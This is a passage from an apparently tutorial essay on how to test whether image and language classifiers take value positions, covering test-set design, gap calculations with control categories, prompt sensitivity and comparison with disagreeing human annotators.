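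Classifiers can also agree because of something irrelevant in the pictures. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* uses 40 classifiers, each from a different family of designs. As its title indicates, a background that makes an object hard for some classifiers to recognize tends to make it hard for others too. If all the roast hens are in kitchens and all the live ones are on grass, forty classifiers might all fail on the roast hens because of the kitchens.

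### Does the analyst put the value there?

The researcher chooses the category, the question and both sets of photographs before the classifier labels any images. A critic can therefore accept every count in the study and still say that the values came from the people who designed it. On this view, the 81-point gap in the hen example exists because live and roast birds look very different and the classifier learned mostly from live ones, not because of any value about eating animals.

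There is good evidence that appearance can produce such gaps. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reports tests with pictures that combine one thing's shape with another's surface texture, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly classify these pictures by shape, whereas the networks tend to classify them by texture. A network trained on Open Images had a similar tendency. A plucked hen keeps much of its shape but loses its feathers, so a classifier that depended on texture might fail to recognize it as a hen even if nobody ate chicken.

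Backgrounds are another possible explanation. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) developed a way to search a large dataset for spurious features, things a classifier has learned to associate with a category although they aren't part of it. Grass could be one for hens. If it is, the classifier would also do badly on a photo of a live hen on a kitchen table, which a researcher could test.

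If every classifier in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* leaned towards "rabbit" on the duck-rabbit pictures, nobody would conclude that the classifiers had expressed a value. Yet the gap would be calculated in the same way as the gap for the hens. The hens are different because people care whether a hen is an animal or a meal, and that concern comes from outside the experiment.

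Penman and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this, because their definition doesn't require a network to have any view about eating animals. If texture explains the gap, the classifier still leaves out roast hens, and knowing why doesn't help the user of the meal-logging app. Rival test sets also make the interpretation easier to check, because the researcher has to choose photographs to represent each answer, and a critic can look at them and object that the second set is darker or more cluttered.

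Researchers can also estimate how much of a gap is due to appearance. Suppose the same classifier recognizes 95 of 100 whole pineapples but only 38 of 100 peeled and cut into rings (these numbers are invented too). That is a gap of 57 points for a fruit that people have no moral objection to slicing. If preparing a hen for the table changes its appearance about as much as slicing changes a pineapple's, appearance might account for 57 of the 81 points, leaving 24 to explain. That is a large assumption, since nobody knows how to equate roasting with slicing, but a rough comparison is better than none. If the gap were 81 points for both, the food interpretation would be hard to defend as an explanation of the classifier's behaviour.

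The definition does not help in choosing the question. The same two sets of hens could represent "animal or food", "alive or dead", "raw material or finished dish", or "feathers or no feathers", and the counts fit all four. Penman and colleagues can argue that one description matters most to people, and they may often be right, but that is an argument about society that more tests of the classifier won't settle.

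One published result has been read in very different ways. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) examined how image classifiers treat farmed animals. According to the summary in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025), ImageNet mostly shows livestock roaming on pasture, and five well-known models, including InceptionV3 and VGG16, were significantly less accurate on animals in indoor housing than on animals outdoors. The later paper treats this gap as a sign that the models generalize poorly to unfamiliar scenes. Hagendorff and colleagues present it as part of a speciesist bias, meaning unjust discrimination based on species, and argue that AI systems help make violence against farmed animals seem normal.

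Neither reading quite matches a value position. Everyone agrees that a hen in a cage is a hen, so a classifier that gives it another label has made an error. People disagree about what an ordinary hen's life looks like, or how much of the industry the public should see, and the classifier bears on these questions only through which photographs it labels correctly. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that most of society shares the attitudes they call speciesist, and that there is no consensus on animals comparable to the one on human rights. They think moral argument shows that the majority is wrong. Readers who accept their argument will see the classifier's errors as a bias, while others may see a value position or just a shortage of photographs taken in barns.

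The analyst would have less influence if several people who don't know the hypothesis looked at the results and each said what question, if any, the pattern bears on. Luccioni and Rolnick did something similar for labels. Their specialists worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If a vegetarian, a farmer and a photographer all looked at the hens and wrote down "food or animal", that reading would be much more convincing than if only the researcher saw it. If the photographer wrote "outdoors or indoors", the researcher would learn of another possible reading before publication.

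Researchers can use words to ask language models about eating animals, which removes some of the guesswork. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, then repeated the same prompts with cats, dogs and dolphins. Because only the animal changed, this is a much tighter comparison than one between two sets of photographs. On average, the models approved of 59.4% of the statements about farmed animals, though Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71.1% of them. For the other animals, the average refusal rate was 95%. The models used euphemisms in 53.8% of cases for farmed animals and 22.2% for the others.

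Feathers or backgrounds can't easily explain such a large difference in answers that explicitly mention the killing. But the approval figure also includes neutral continuations. A model that explained how to cut up a chicken, without saying whether anyone should, would count as approving. Many animal advocates would agree with that score, though many cooks would say the model had only answered the question.

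## Designing the test and computing the result

*Speciesism in AI* could change the animal in a prompt and leave the rest alone, but for many questions, researchers can't change one detail without changing others. Anyone planning a new study has to choose a question, a way to build the inputs and a calculation, and should make most of these choices before the classifier labels anything.

Suppose a photo archive tags its pictures automatically, and one of the tags is "home". A researcher wants to know whether the classifier that assigns the tags applies "home" only to houses and flats or also to tents and vans that people live in. The answer affects what a picture editor finds when searching the archive for "home".

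### Stating the question and committing to a reading

The researcher first has to show that, and why, people disagree about a question such as whether a tent is a home. Some would say it is, because a home is wherever a person sleeps, keeps their belongings and expects to be left alone. Others would object that calling a tent a home makes the lack of a house sound acceptable. Both reasons are moral, so inspecting the tent can't settle the disagreement.

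A small pilot can check this. Twenty people label a few dozen photographs and write a sentence about each doubtful one. If they disagree only because some of them thought the tent was for a camping trip, the photographs are unclear, and better ones (with a stove, a doormat and a row of shoes) will end the disagreement. If they still disagree when everyone knows that somebody lives in the tent, the question is contested.

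Next the researcher writes a dated note setting out which result will count as which position. For the archive, the classifier might count as leaning towards reserving "home" for buildings if, after a correction for the setting, the gap in favour of houses is at least 10 percentage points and its 95% interval is above zero. If the interval lies wholly between −10 and +10 points, the classifier has no position worth reporting. Any other result is inconclusive, except a clear gap in favour of tents.

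With the planned 100 photographs in each set, the study can detect a position but can't show that the model has none. The interval in the calculation below is about 32 points wide, so it can't fit inside a 20-point band.

The note should also list every category that the researcher plans to test. Testing 118 categories, the number Penman and colleagues picked out, at the usual 5% level would produce about six "significant" gaps by chance, even if the classifier took no positions. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, applied it when they looked for links between the 3,307 values they had found in responses from Anthropic's model Claude and the tasks where those values appeared.

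### Three ways to build the inputs

Rival test sets, the design used in the ImageNet study, would here consist of 100 ordinary photographs of houses and flats and 100 of lived-in tents and vans. Their main advantage is that they resemble what the archive receives. But, like the hens on grass and in kitchens, the two sets also differ in their surroundings, because tents stand under bridges and among bags, often in worse light. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) note that the accuracy of image classifiers typically drops sharply even when a dataset changes only slightly, although the ranking of the classifiers holds up well. So a researcher should expect some gap between two sets of photographs even if it has nothing to do with values.

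Matched pairs, which are identical except for one element, remove most of these differences. For a text classifier, the pair might be "Maria has lived in this flat for three years and has just painted the door" and the same sentence with "van" in place of "flat". Hate-speech researchers have built datasets that vary several elements at once. Editing software can now make such swaps in images. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) investigates an image classifier by finding the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest scores, using an image-editing model to change one aspect of a picture, and checking how the score changes.

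Edits can mislead because the editing model may leave traces that lower the score whatever it changes. The researcher should include sham edits, such as repainting the front door, to check for this. A harder problem is that the context may be part of what people disagree about. If software replaces a house with a tent but leaves the trimmed lawn, the picture looks like a child is camping in the garden, and hardly anyone would call the tent a home.

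A graded series runs from one side of the boundary to the other and shows where the label changes. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* demonstrates the technique on ducks and rabbits, where nobody has a stake in the answer. Its pictures come from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The program turns a phrase into a list of numbers, so the researchers could blend the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in any proportion. They made 300 pictures in which the rabbit's share, α, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and had to answer "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers, which in its simplest form is

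P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − t)))

Here t is the tipping point, the blend at which "rabbit" and "duck" are equally likely, and β measures how abruptly the answers change around it.

For the eight classifiers, the researchers combined the probabilities of ImageNet's three rabbit categories and two duck categories into a single probability of "rabbit". They drew random answers with that probability to imitate 19 participants. People's average tipping point was between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how strictly the image generator followed its text. The classifiers' tipping points were between 0.36 and 0.46, so they needed less rabbit in the blend for "rabbit" to become the more likely answer. The difference was similar but smaller in a second series, from elephant to rabbit, although one old classifier, AlexNet, leaned towards the elephant.

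0.5 is only the midpoint of one program's scale, so a distance from 0.5 means little by itself. The difference between classifiers and people is more informative because both judged the same pictures. The study doesn't show whether that difference comes from the classifiers' training or from something odd about generated images.

Some contested questions have a natural scale, which avoids the problem of the midpoint. For example, a test could use sentences in which someone has lived in a van for one night, a week, a month, six months, two years or ten years. If a text classifier started to output "home" at around four months, most readers would understand the result and could say whether they agreed.

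A researcher who can run only one design should probably use rival sets with a control category, since they most resemble the classifier's ordinary work. Pairs are better for finding which feature causes a gap, and a series is better for finding the point at which the classifier's decision changes.

### Computing the gap

Suppose that the archive's classifier tags 82 of the 100 houses and flats as "home", and 47 of the 100 tents and vans. The gap is 0.82 − 0.47 = 0.35. Another 200 photographs would have given somewhat different counts, and the standard error (SE) estimates how much the gap would typically vary:

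SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.47 × 0.53/100) ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.23 to 0.47. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the classifier favours buildings.

The researcher then adds a control category, one that goes through the same change of setting but raises no contested question. Bicycles will do, because a bicycle leaning against a tent is as much a bicycle as one leaning against a house. The classifier recognises 90 of 100 bicycles beside houses and flats and 78 of 100 beside tents and vans. That gap of 0.12 can't come from any view about housing. Its standard error, by the same formula, is 0.051. The difference between the two gaps is

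0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23, with SE = √(0.063² + 0.051²) ≈ 0.081

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.39.

The claim is now weaker but better supported. The estimate has shrunk by a third, because part of the original gap also appeared where nothing was in dispute. The interval has widened, because the control gap is itself an estimate with its own error. At the lower end of the interval, 7 points, users of the archive might never notice the difference. Before the control was added, a critic could have blamed the whole 35-point gap on poor light and cluttered pavements. A critic who argues this now has to explain why the same surroundings produced a gap of only 12 points for bicycles.

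The subtraction assumes that the setting lowers every category's recognition rate by the same number of percentage points. An equally reasonable assumption is that it divides the odds of recognition by the same factor. The odds fall from 82:18 to 47:53 for homes, a factor of 5.1, and from 90:10 to 78:22 for bicycles, a factor of 2.5. The first factor is about twice the second, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.7, which includes 1, or no difference. The same four counts therefore support the claim when measured in percentage points but are inconclusive when measured in odds. The researcher should state in the dated note which scale they will use. With 250 photographs in each set and the same rates, the interval would exclude "no difference" on both scales, though only just for the odds.

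The correction for many tests matters here too. A difference of 0.23 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is enough if the researcher tested ten categories, but not if "home" was the most striking of 118 categories, because the threshold is then about 3.5 standard errors.

Bicycles control for the surroundings but not for the look of the dwelling. The classifier might miss tents because their shape is unusual for a home. Houseboats and converted lighthouses would test this, since few people would deny that a family living in one has a home there. If the classifier tags only half of those, shape is the more likely explanation. The tag could also depend on a spurious feature such as a front lawn, and editing the lawns out of the house photographs would show whether it does.

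Matched pairs need a different formula, because the two photographs in a pair are not independent. Suppose the 200 photographs had been 100 pairs, with 45 tagged "home" in both versions, 37 only in the house version, 2 only in the tent version and 16 in neither. The rates are still 82% and 47%. The standard error now depends on the 39 pairs in which the tag changed:

SE = √(39 − 35²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.052

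The same number of photographs thus gives a more precise gap, and the advantage grows as fewer pairs change in the unexpected direction.

When no simple formula gives the uncertainty of a result, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own items, allowing repeats, and recompute the result. They do this a few thousand times to see how much the result varies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses 2,000 such samples to compare language models as content moderators, with about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Around 100 items per dataset were enough to rank the models and to tell whether each one mostly flagged harmless content or missed harmful content, but estimating the size of a modest gap takes more.

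### What changes with a prompted classifier

A prompted classifier's decision also depends on how its instruction is worded. The best-known warning about this comes from research on political questionnaires. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis.

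Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of those studies had pressed the models to pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues tried ten models without that pressure, five gave at most one usable answer, and even the model that answered most often gave none for about a quarter of the statements. When they did press the models, small changes in wording had large effects on the results. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion, rather than how it perceived a statement, moved its result further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

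These models are long out of date, but later studies repeat the warning and address it by testing many set-ups. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used 11 paraphrases of every statement in each of 14 languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models under 300 set-ups each, varying the language, instruction, order of the options and several other things. Trying every combination would have taken up to 134,400 set-ups, so the study used a sample in which each wording, language and format appeared about equally often. Both studies find that larger models fall on the libertarian left on average. An average over many set-ups is therefore more trustworthy than any single answer, though it still depends on which set-ups were included.

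The same approach works for classification, where labels also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), supposedly equivalent versions of a prompt gave significantly different labels. Restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by only about 3. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares bare prompts with ones that state the task and the permitted labels, and argues that the bare prompts cause much of the instability.

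A researcher studying value positions can use only part of that remedy. The prompt can safely state the permitted answers, but a rule such as "count any place where someone lives" settles the contested question, as "count cooked lobster too" did. A test with that rule would only measure whether the model follows it. But if the archive's own prompt contains such a rule, the test should include it too.

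Instability can also be informative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 versions of a prompt on each text and measured how much the labels varied. For a yes-or-no label, the measure is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of prompts that produce a yes. It is 0 if all the prompts give the same label and 0.5 if they split evenly. The texts whose labels varied most were often ones that people also found ambiguous, though this pattern was stronger for some models than for others. If the archive's model gives the same answer for houses under every wording but its answer for tents changes with the wording, the tents lie near its decision boundary, and the researcher should report this variation instead of only an average.

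Hu tested four models on three datasets. Paraphrasing the instruction changed which kind of mistake was most common in one of the 12 combinations, and replacing the option letters with "flag" and "do not flag" changed it in four, all involving the same two models. The order of the options is a separate problem, and a model's accuracy does not reveal it. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), which used labels that form a scale, replacing numbers with ordinary words raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the share of predictions that flipped with the order of the labels rose by 59.5 points.

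Running every item in both orders and averaging the results cancels a preference for one position, but it can also make a model that ignores the pictures look neutral. A model that always picks the first option would choose "home" half the time for houses and half the time for tents, so its gap would be zero. Debevc and colleagues found something similar in the smallest model they tested, which was near the centre of the political map because its answers had no consistent direction. A test therefore needs some easy items, such as an ordinary family house and a parking meter, to show that the model can do the task.

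It is usually better to spend a fixed budget on 20 wordings of a prompt than on 20 repeats of one. Across three random seeds, the error rates in Hu's main comparison had a standard deviation of at most 0.012, partly because each model gave its most likely answer. Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's answers. At low temperatures the answers looked steadier but became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The researcher should compute the gap for each wording and report the mean and the range, without treating 100 photographs under 20 wordings as 2,000 independent photographs. If the gap runs from 0.12 to 0.44, its direction is clear but its size is uncertain. If a third of the wordings reverse its sign, the researcher has no general position to report.

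Forcing a model to answer yes or no can produce a position it would not otherwise express. Given a third option, "people would disagree about this", the archive's model might choose it for most of the tents. The researcher should run both versions and report how often the model chooses the third option. If the archive accepts only yes or no, the forced answers still determine which pictures carry the tag. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people actually use it and limiting claims to that setting, and both recommendations apply here.

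The model can change after the study, and successive versions with the same name can behave differently. One version of Mistral 7B gave a usable answer to every statement under all four forcing prompts that Röttger and colleagues tried, whereas its successor did best under the mildest. A report should give the exact version and date and keep the individual decisions as well as the totals, so that anyone can run the same items again after an update.

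### Stated opinions and actual decisions

The evidence so far suggests that asking a language model whether a tent can be a home would be a poor way to predict its decisions, though it would take much less work than testing the model with photographs.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with what the models did in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, and recommended neighbourhoods to people whose profiles differed only in race to test for racism. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in humans. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and were negative for sexism and racism, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. For example,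 Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similarly weak match between the values that ten models declared and those they acted on in written scenarios. The models agreed closely with each other within each kind of test, so consistent results in one kind don't guarantee similar results in the other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several more studies that found such a mismatch.

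None of these tasks is classification, but Debevc and colleagues tested that link directly by telling models to adopt political personas. The personas greatly changed the models' questionnaire scores. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Gemma 3 12B started at −2.73 and moved to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. The personas had a much smaller effect when the models had to decide whether posts were hate speech. The standard deviation in the probability of "hate" was at most 0.13, though that could still change the decision on a post close to the threshold. In another task, judging whether the wording of 30 debate topics was positive or negative about its target, the ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points on average. So political framing can affect classification, but nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from the questionnaire.

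The mismatch has several plausible explanations. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or race may trigger caution that a model learned in training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A question about tents in general also leaves out the details that decide a particular case, such as the doormat, the bags and the bridge overhead. And a model can produce a sensible principle about homes without applying it when it labels a picture.

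The behavioural tests have weaknesses too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) agrees that questionnaires give a false picture, but points out that many of the tasks used to check them have no independently established link to the trait. A low correlation could therefore mean that the task is a bad measure of sexism. Someone studying a classifier is in a better position, because they want to measure the decisions themselves, not a hidden attitude behind them. Huang and colleagues similarly looked for values in what Claude wrote to users instead of asking it to describe itself. It is still worth asking the archive's model for its view of tents and reporting the answer separately, particularly if the company that sells the model cites such answers as evidence of neutrality.

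### Common failures

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question isn't contested | People agree once they know what the picture shows | Treat the result as an error, or choose another question |
| The researcher found the position by searching | One striking gap from many categories, and no dated note | Correct for the number of tests, then repeat the test on new inputs |
| The setting causes the gap | The control category has a gap of similar size | Report the difference between the gaps, and match the settings more closely |
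| The object merely looks unusual | The classifier also misses unusual examples that nobody disputes | Add a set of such examples and compare |
| The editing causes the gap | Sham edits lower the score too | Compare real edits with sham edits |
| The midpoint of a series is arbitrary | The tipping point moves with the image generator's settings | Compare classifiers or people on the same series, or use a natural scale |
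| The sample is too small | The interval includes both no gap and a large one | Collect more inputs, and don't report "no position" |
| The model prefers one answer position | Swapping the options changes its decisions | Run both orders, and include easy items |
| The result depends on one wording | The gap changes sign under a paraphrase | Sample many wordings and report the range |
| The format forces a choice | The model often picks "people would disagree" when it can | Report both formats, and say which one the real system uses |
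| The model has changed | The same items get different labels at a later date | Record the version, keep every decision and rerun the items |
| Stated opinions replace decisions | The model's general answer doesn't match its labels | Test the decisions, and report the opinions separately |

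## Comparing the classifier's position with people's

The photo archive's classifier tends to apply the tag "home" to buildings. People differ on whether to do this, with many on each side. To find out whose labels the classifier's tags match most closely, a researcher needs to have people label the same photographs and keep each person's answers.

### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets, like ImageNet, keep only the most common label. If 60 of 100 people call a photographed tent a home, the photograph is labeled "home", just like a photograph of a brick house that all 100 call a home. The labels don't show that 40 people disagreed about the tent. Training a classifier on these labels also ignores the disagreement, because the penalty for a given score is the same for both photographs.

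With few annotators, the label of a disputed item is also partly luck. Suppose 60% of a large population would call the tent a home, and a project asks five people at random. The chance that at least three of them say no is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

So in about a third of such projects the ground truth would be "not a home", and a classifier that agreed with most people would be marked wrong.

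Majority votes also tend to make a classifier look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares language models with three human coders. Replacing the individual coders with their majority vote raised agreement by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, even though the texts and the models' answers stayed the same. Some of the readings the vote removed may have been defensible.

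### Who disagrees, and about what

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to explain such disagreements. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, such as how harmful they thought hate speech was. One set of questions came from an established psychological scale of racist beliefs.

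People who scored high on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. People who valued the freedom to say offensive things also gave lower ratings (−0.47), and people who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ones (0.53). An annotator's race made less difference. Black annotators gave these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and white annotators gave them 3.59.

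Conservatives gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings than liberals did, but found the swearing more offensive. A classifier that resembles conservative annotators on one kind of post may therefore resemble liberal ones on another.

A second study was more like an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators' ratings were again linked to their racist beliefs and to how harmful they thought hate speech was. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. That difference just missed statistical significance, and both correlations are weak, so the classifier's scores didn't closely track either group's ratings.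 Sap and colleagues call this part a pilot, which seems right.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than the usual three to five. They had 123 Americans from several age and ethnic groups each judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A safety expert at the company also labelled each conversation. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with 30% called unsafe only by the expert and 4% only by the crowd. A developer who used the expert labels as ground truth would get a stricter classifier than one who used the crowd's, and each classifier would appear to make many errors when scored against the other set of labels.

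Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found a similar split in a dataset where two experts and two crowdworkers had judged which of two chatbot answers was better. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two pairs gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha also had three language models judge a sample of the answers, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. How often a model "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

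### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Many researchers now treat disagreement among annotators as information. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes the earlier work behind this view, including a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another. People kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement.

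But some annotators are tired or rush, and a researcher who keeps every label also keeps their mistakes. *ToxiREX* (2026) gives an idea of how much apparent disagreement is real. Its annotators reviewed their conflicting labels for toxic comments and sorted them into errors, answers that didn't truly conflict, and subjective differences. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments before the review, depending on the question, and on at least 72% for every question afterward. Most of the remaining conflicts were subjective, meaning that the annotators still disagreed but accepted the other reading as valid. A study of value positions needs this kind of disagreement.

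Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work. The signs were finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Relying on the second sign alone is risky, because someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's words can't harm anybody would also mark all 350 conversations "safe". Aroyo and colleagues concede that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere belief from noise.

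The worst method is to drop people because they often differ from the majority. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators labelling 500 items. Four fifths of the annotators were in one group and one fifth in another, and they sometimes answered at random. Older methods, which treat the consensus as correct, got the minority's answer wrong more often as the number of items the groups truly disagreed on increased. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an older method. These figures are probably a best case, because the simulated groups matched NUTMEG's assumption that each group has a single answer to every item.

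For the archive, the researcher could show everyone some photographs twice, a few days apart, mix in easy ones such as the parking meter, and ask for a one-sentence reason for a sample of the answers. A careless person will get easy photographs wrong and contradict earlier answers. Someone who sincerely thinks that a tent isn't a home will usually be consistent, get the parking meter right and have a reason.

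The remedy for disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or removing annotators who make errors, and writing better instructions where the old ones were unclear or where labels depend on the annotators' values. Giving instructions on value-dependent labels makes sense for a company that wants consistent labels, but in a study of value positions it would settle the contested question for the annotators, as a rule in the prompt would for the classifier.

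### Measuring who is closer

With usable labels from two groups, the simplest comparison is the share of items on which the classifier's label matches each group's majority. A useless classifier can score well on this measure. If a group's majority would flag 10 of 100 posts as hate speech, a moderation system that never flags anything matches the group's majority on 90% of the posts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

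κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sides labelled independently, each at its own rate. The system that never flags has p_e = 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which equals its p_o, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system flags 40 of 100 posts, while the majority of group A would flag 50 and the majority of group B would flag 20.

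| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and majority both flag | 35 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 55 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The classifier is closer to A than to B on both measures, but the gap is wider on kappa because more of its agreement with B would be expected by chance.

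Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is rare. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt various political personas and judge whether memes were hateful. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes. Its average kappa between personas from the same corner of the political map was 0.41. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.93 for the same labels. Either number alone would mislead a reader, so a study should also report the counts.

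Kappa and simple agreement both reduce each group to its majority, so they lose how the group was split, for example 60 to 40. A distance between distributions keeps this information, and for a yes-or-no label it is the difference between two shares. Suppose 70% of group A and 35% of group B would flag a joke about a religion, and the system gives the joke a score of 0.60. The system's distance is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 from A and 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 from B. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the joke, so its decision also matches A's majority.

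The two measures can give different results. At a score of 0.51, the system would be 0.19 from A and 0.16 from B, so it would be closer to B but still flag the joke, as A's majority wants. If the service removes whatever the system flags, only the flag affects the person who posted the joke. A score of 0.60 might reflect uncertainty about what the joke says rather than a forecast that 60% of people would object to it. The researcher can check by collecting the items that score around 0.60 and calculating what share of people flagged them.

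Answers on a scale need one more step. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness, from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have the same average, but the men cluster near the middle while the women are split. The Wasserstein distance picks this up. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to turn it into the other:

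W = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_(N−1) − Q_(N−1)|

where N is the number of possible answers and P_k and Q_k are the shares of each group that chose answer k or lower. For the men these shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and for the women 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. So W = 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, out of a possible 4.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made this distance the basis of OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They defined a model's alignment with a group as the average, over all the questions, of

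1 − W / (N − 1)

which is 1 for a perfect match. By this formula, the moderation system's alignment on the joke is 0.90 with group A and 0.75 with group B. The survey data covered 60 demographic groups, and the study tested nine language models. One of them, text-davinci-003, had an alignment of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who were very conservative.

The study makes these scores easier to interpret by computing the same score between groups of people. Most of the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. This was partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while even people of the same party were divided. In the joke example, a system that gave a score of 1.00 would match A's majority but still be 0.30 away from A.

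Those models are long obsolete, but the measure is still in use. Occhipinti and colleagues applied it to 23 newer models that rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. When not told whose view to take, the models trained to follow instructions gave ratings closest to those of white annotators and those of college-educated annotators. Their average alignment with white annotators was 0.047 higher than with Black annotators.

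### How an average hides opposite leanings

Suppose the moderation system also handles insults aimed at the police, and here the groups' views are reversed.

| Posts | Group A would flag | Group B would flag | System's score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 jokes about a religion | 70% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50 insults to the police | 35% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
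| All 100 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The system removes whatever either group objects to, so it goes against B's majority on every joke and against A's on every insult. Many members of both groups might dislike this policy. A company could still truthfully advertise the system as balanced, because on average it is equally far from both groups.

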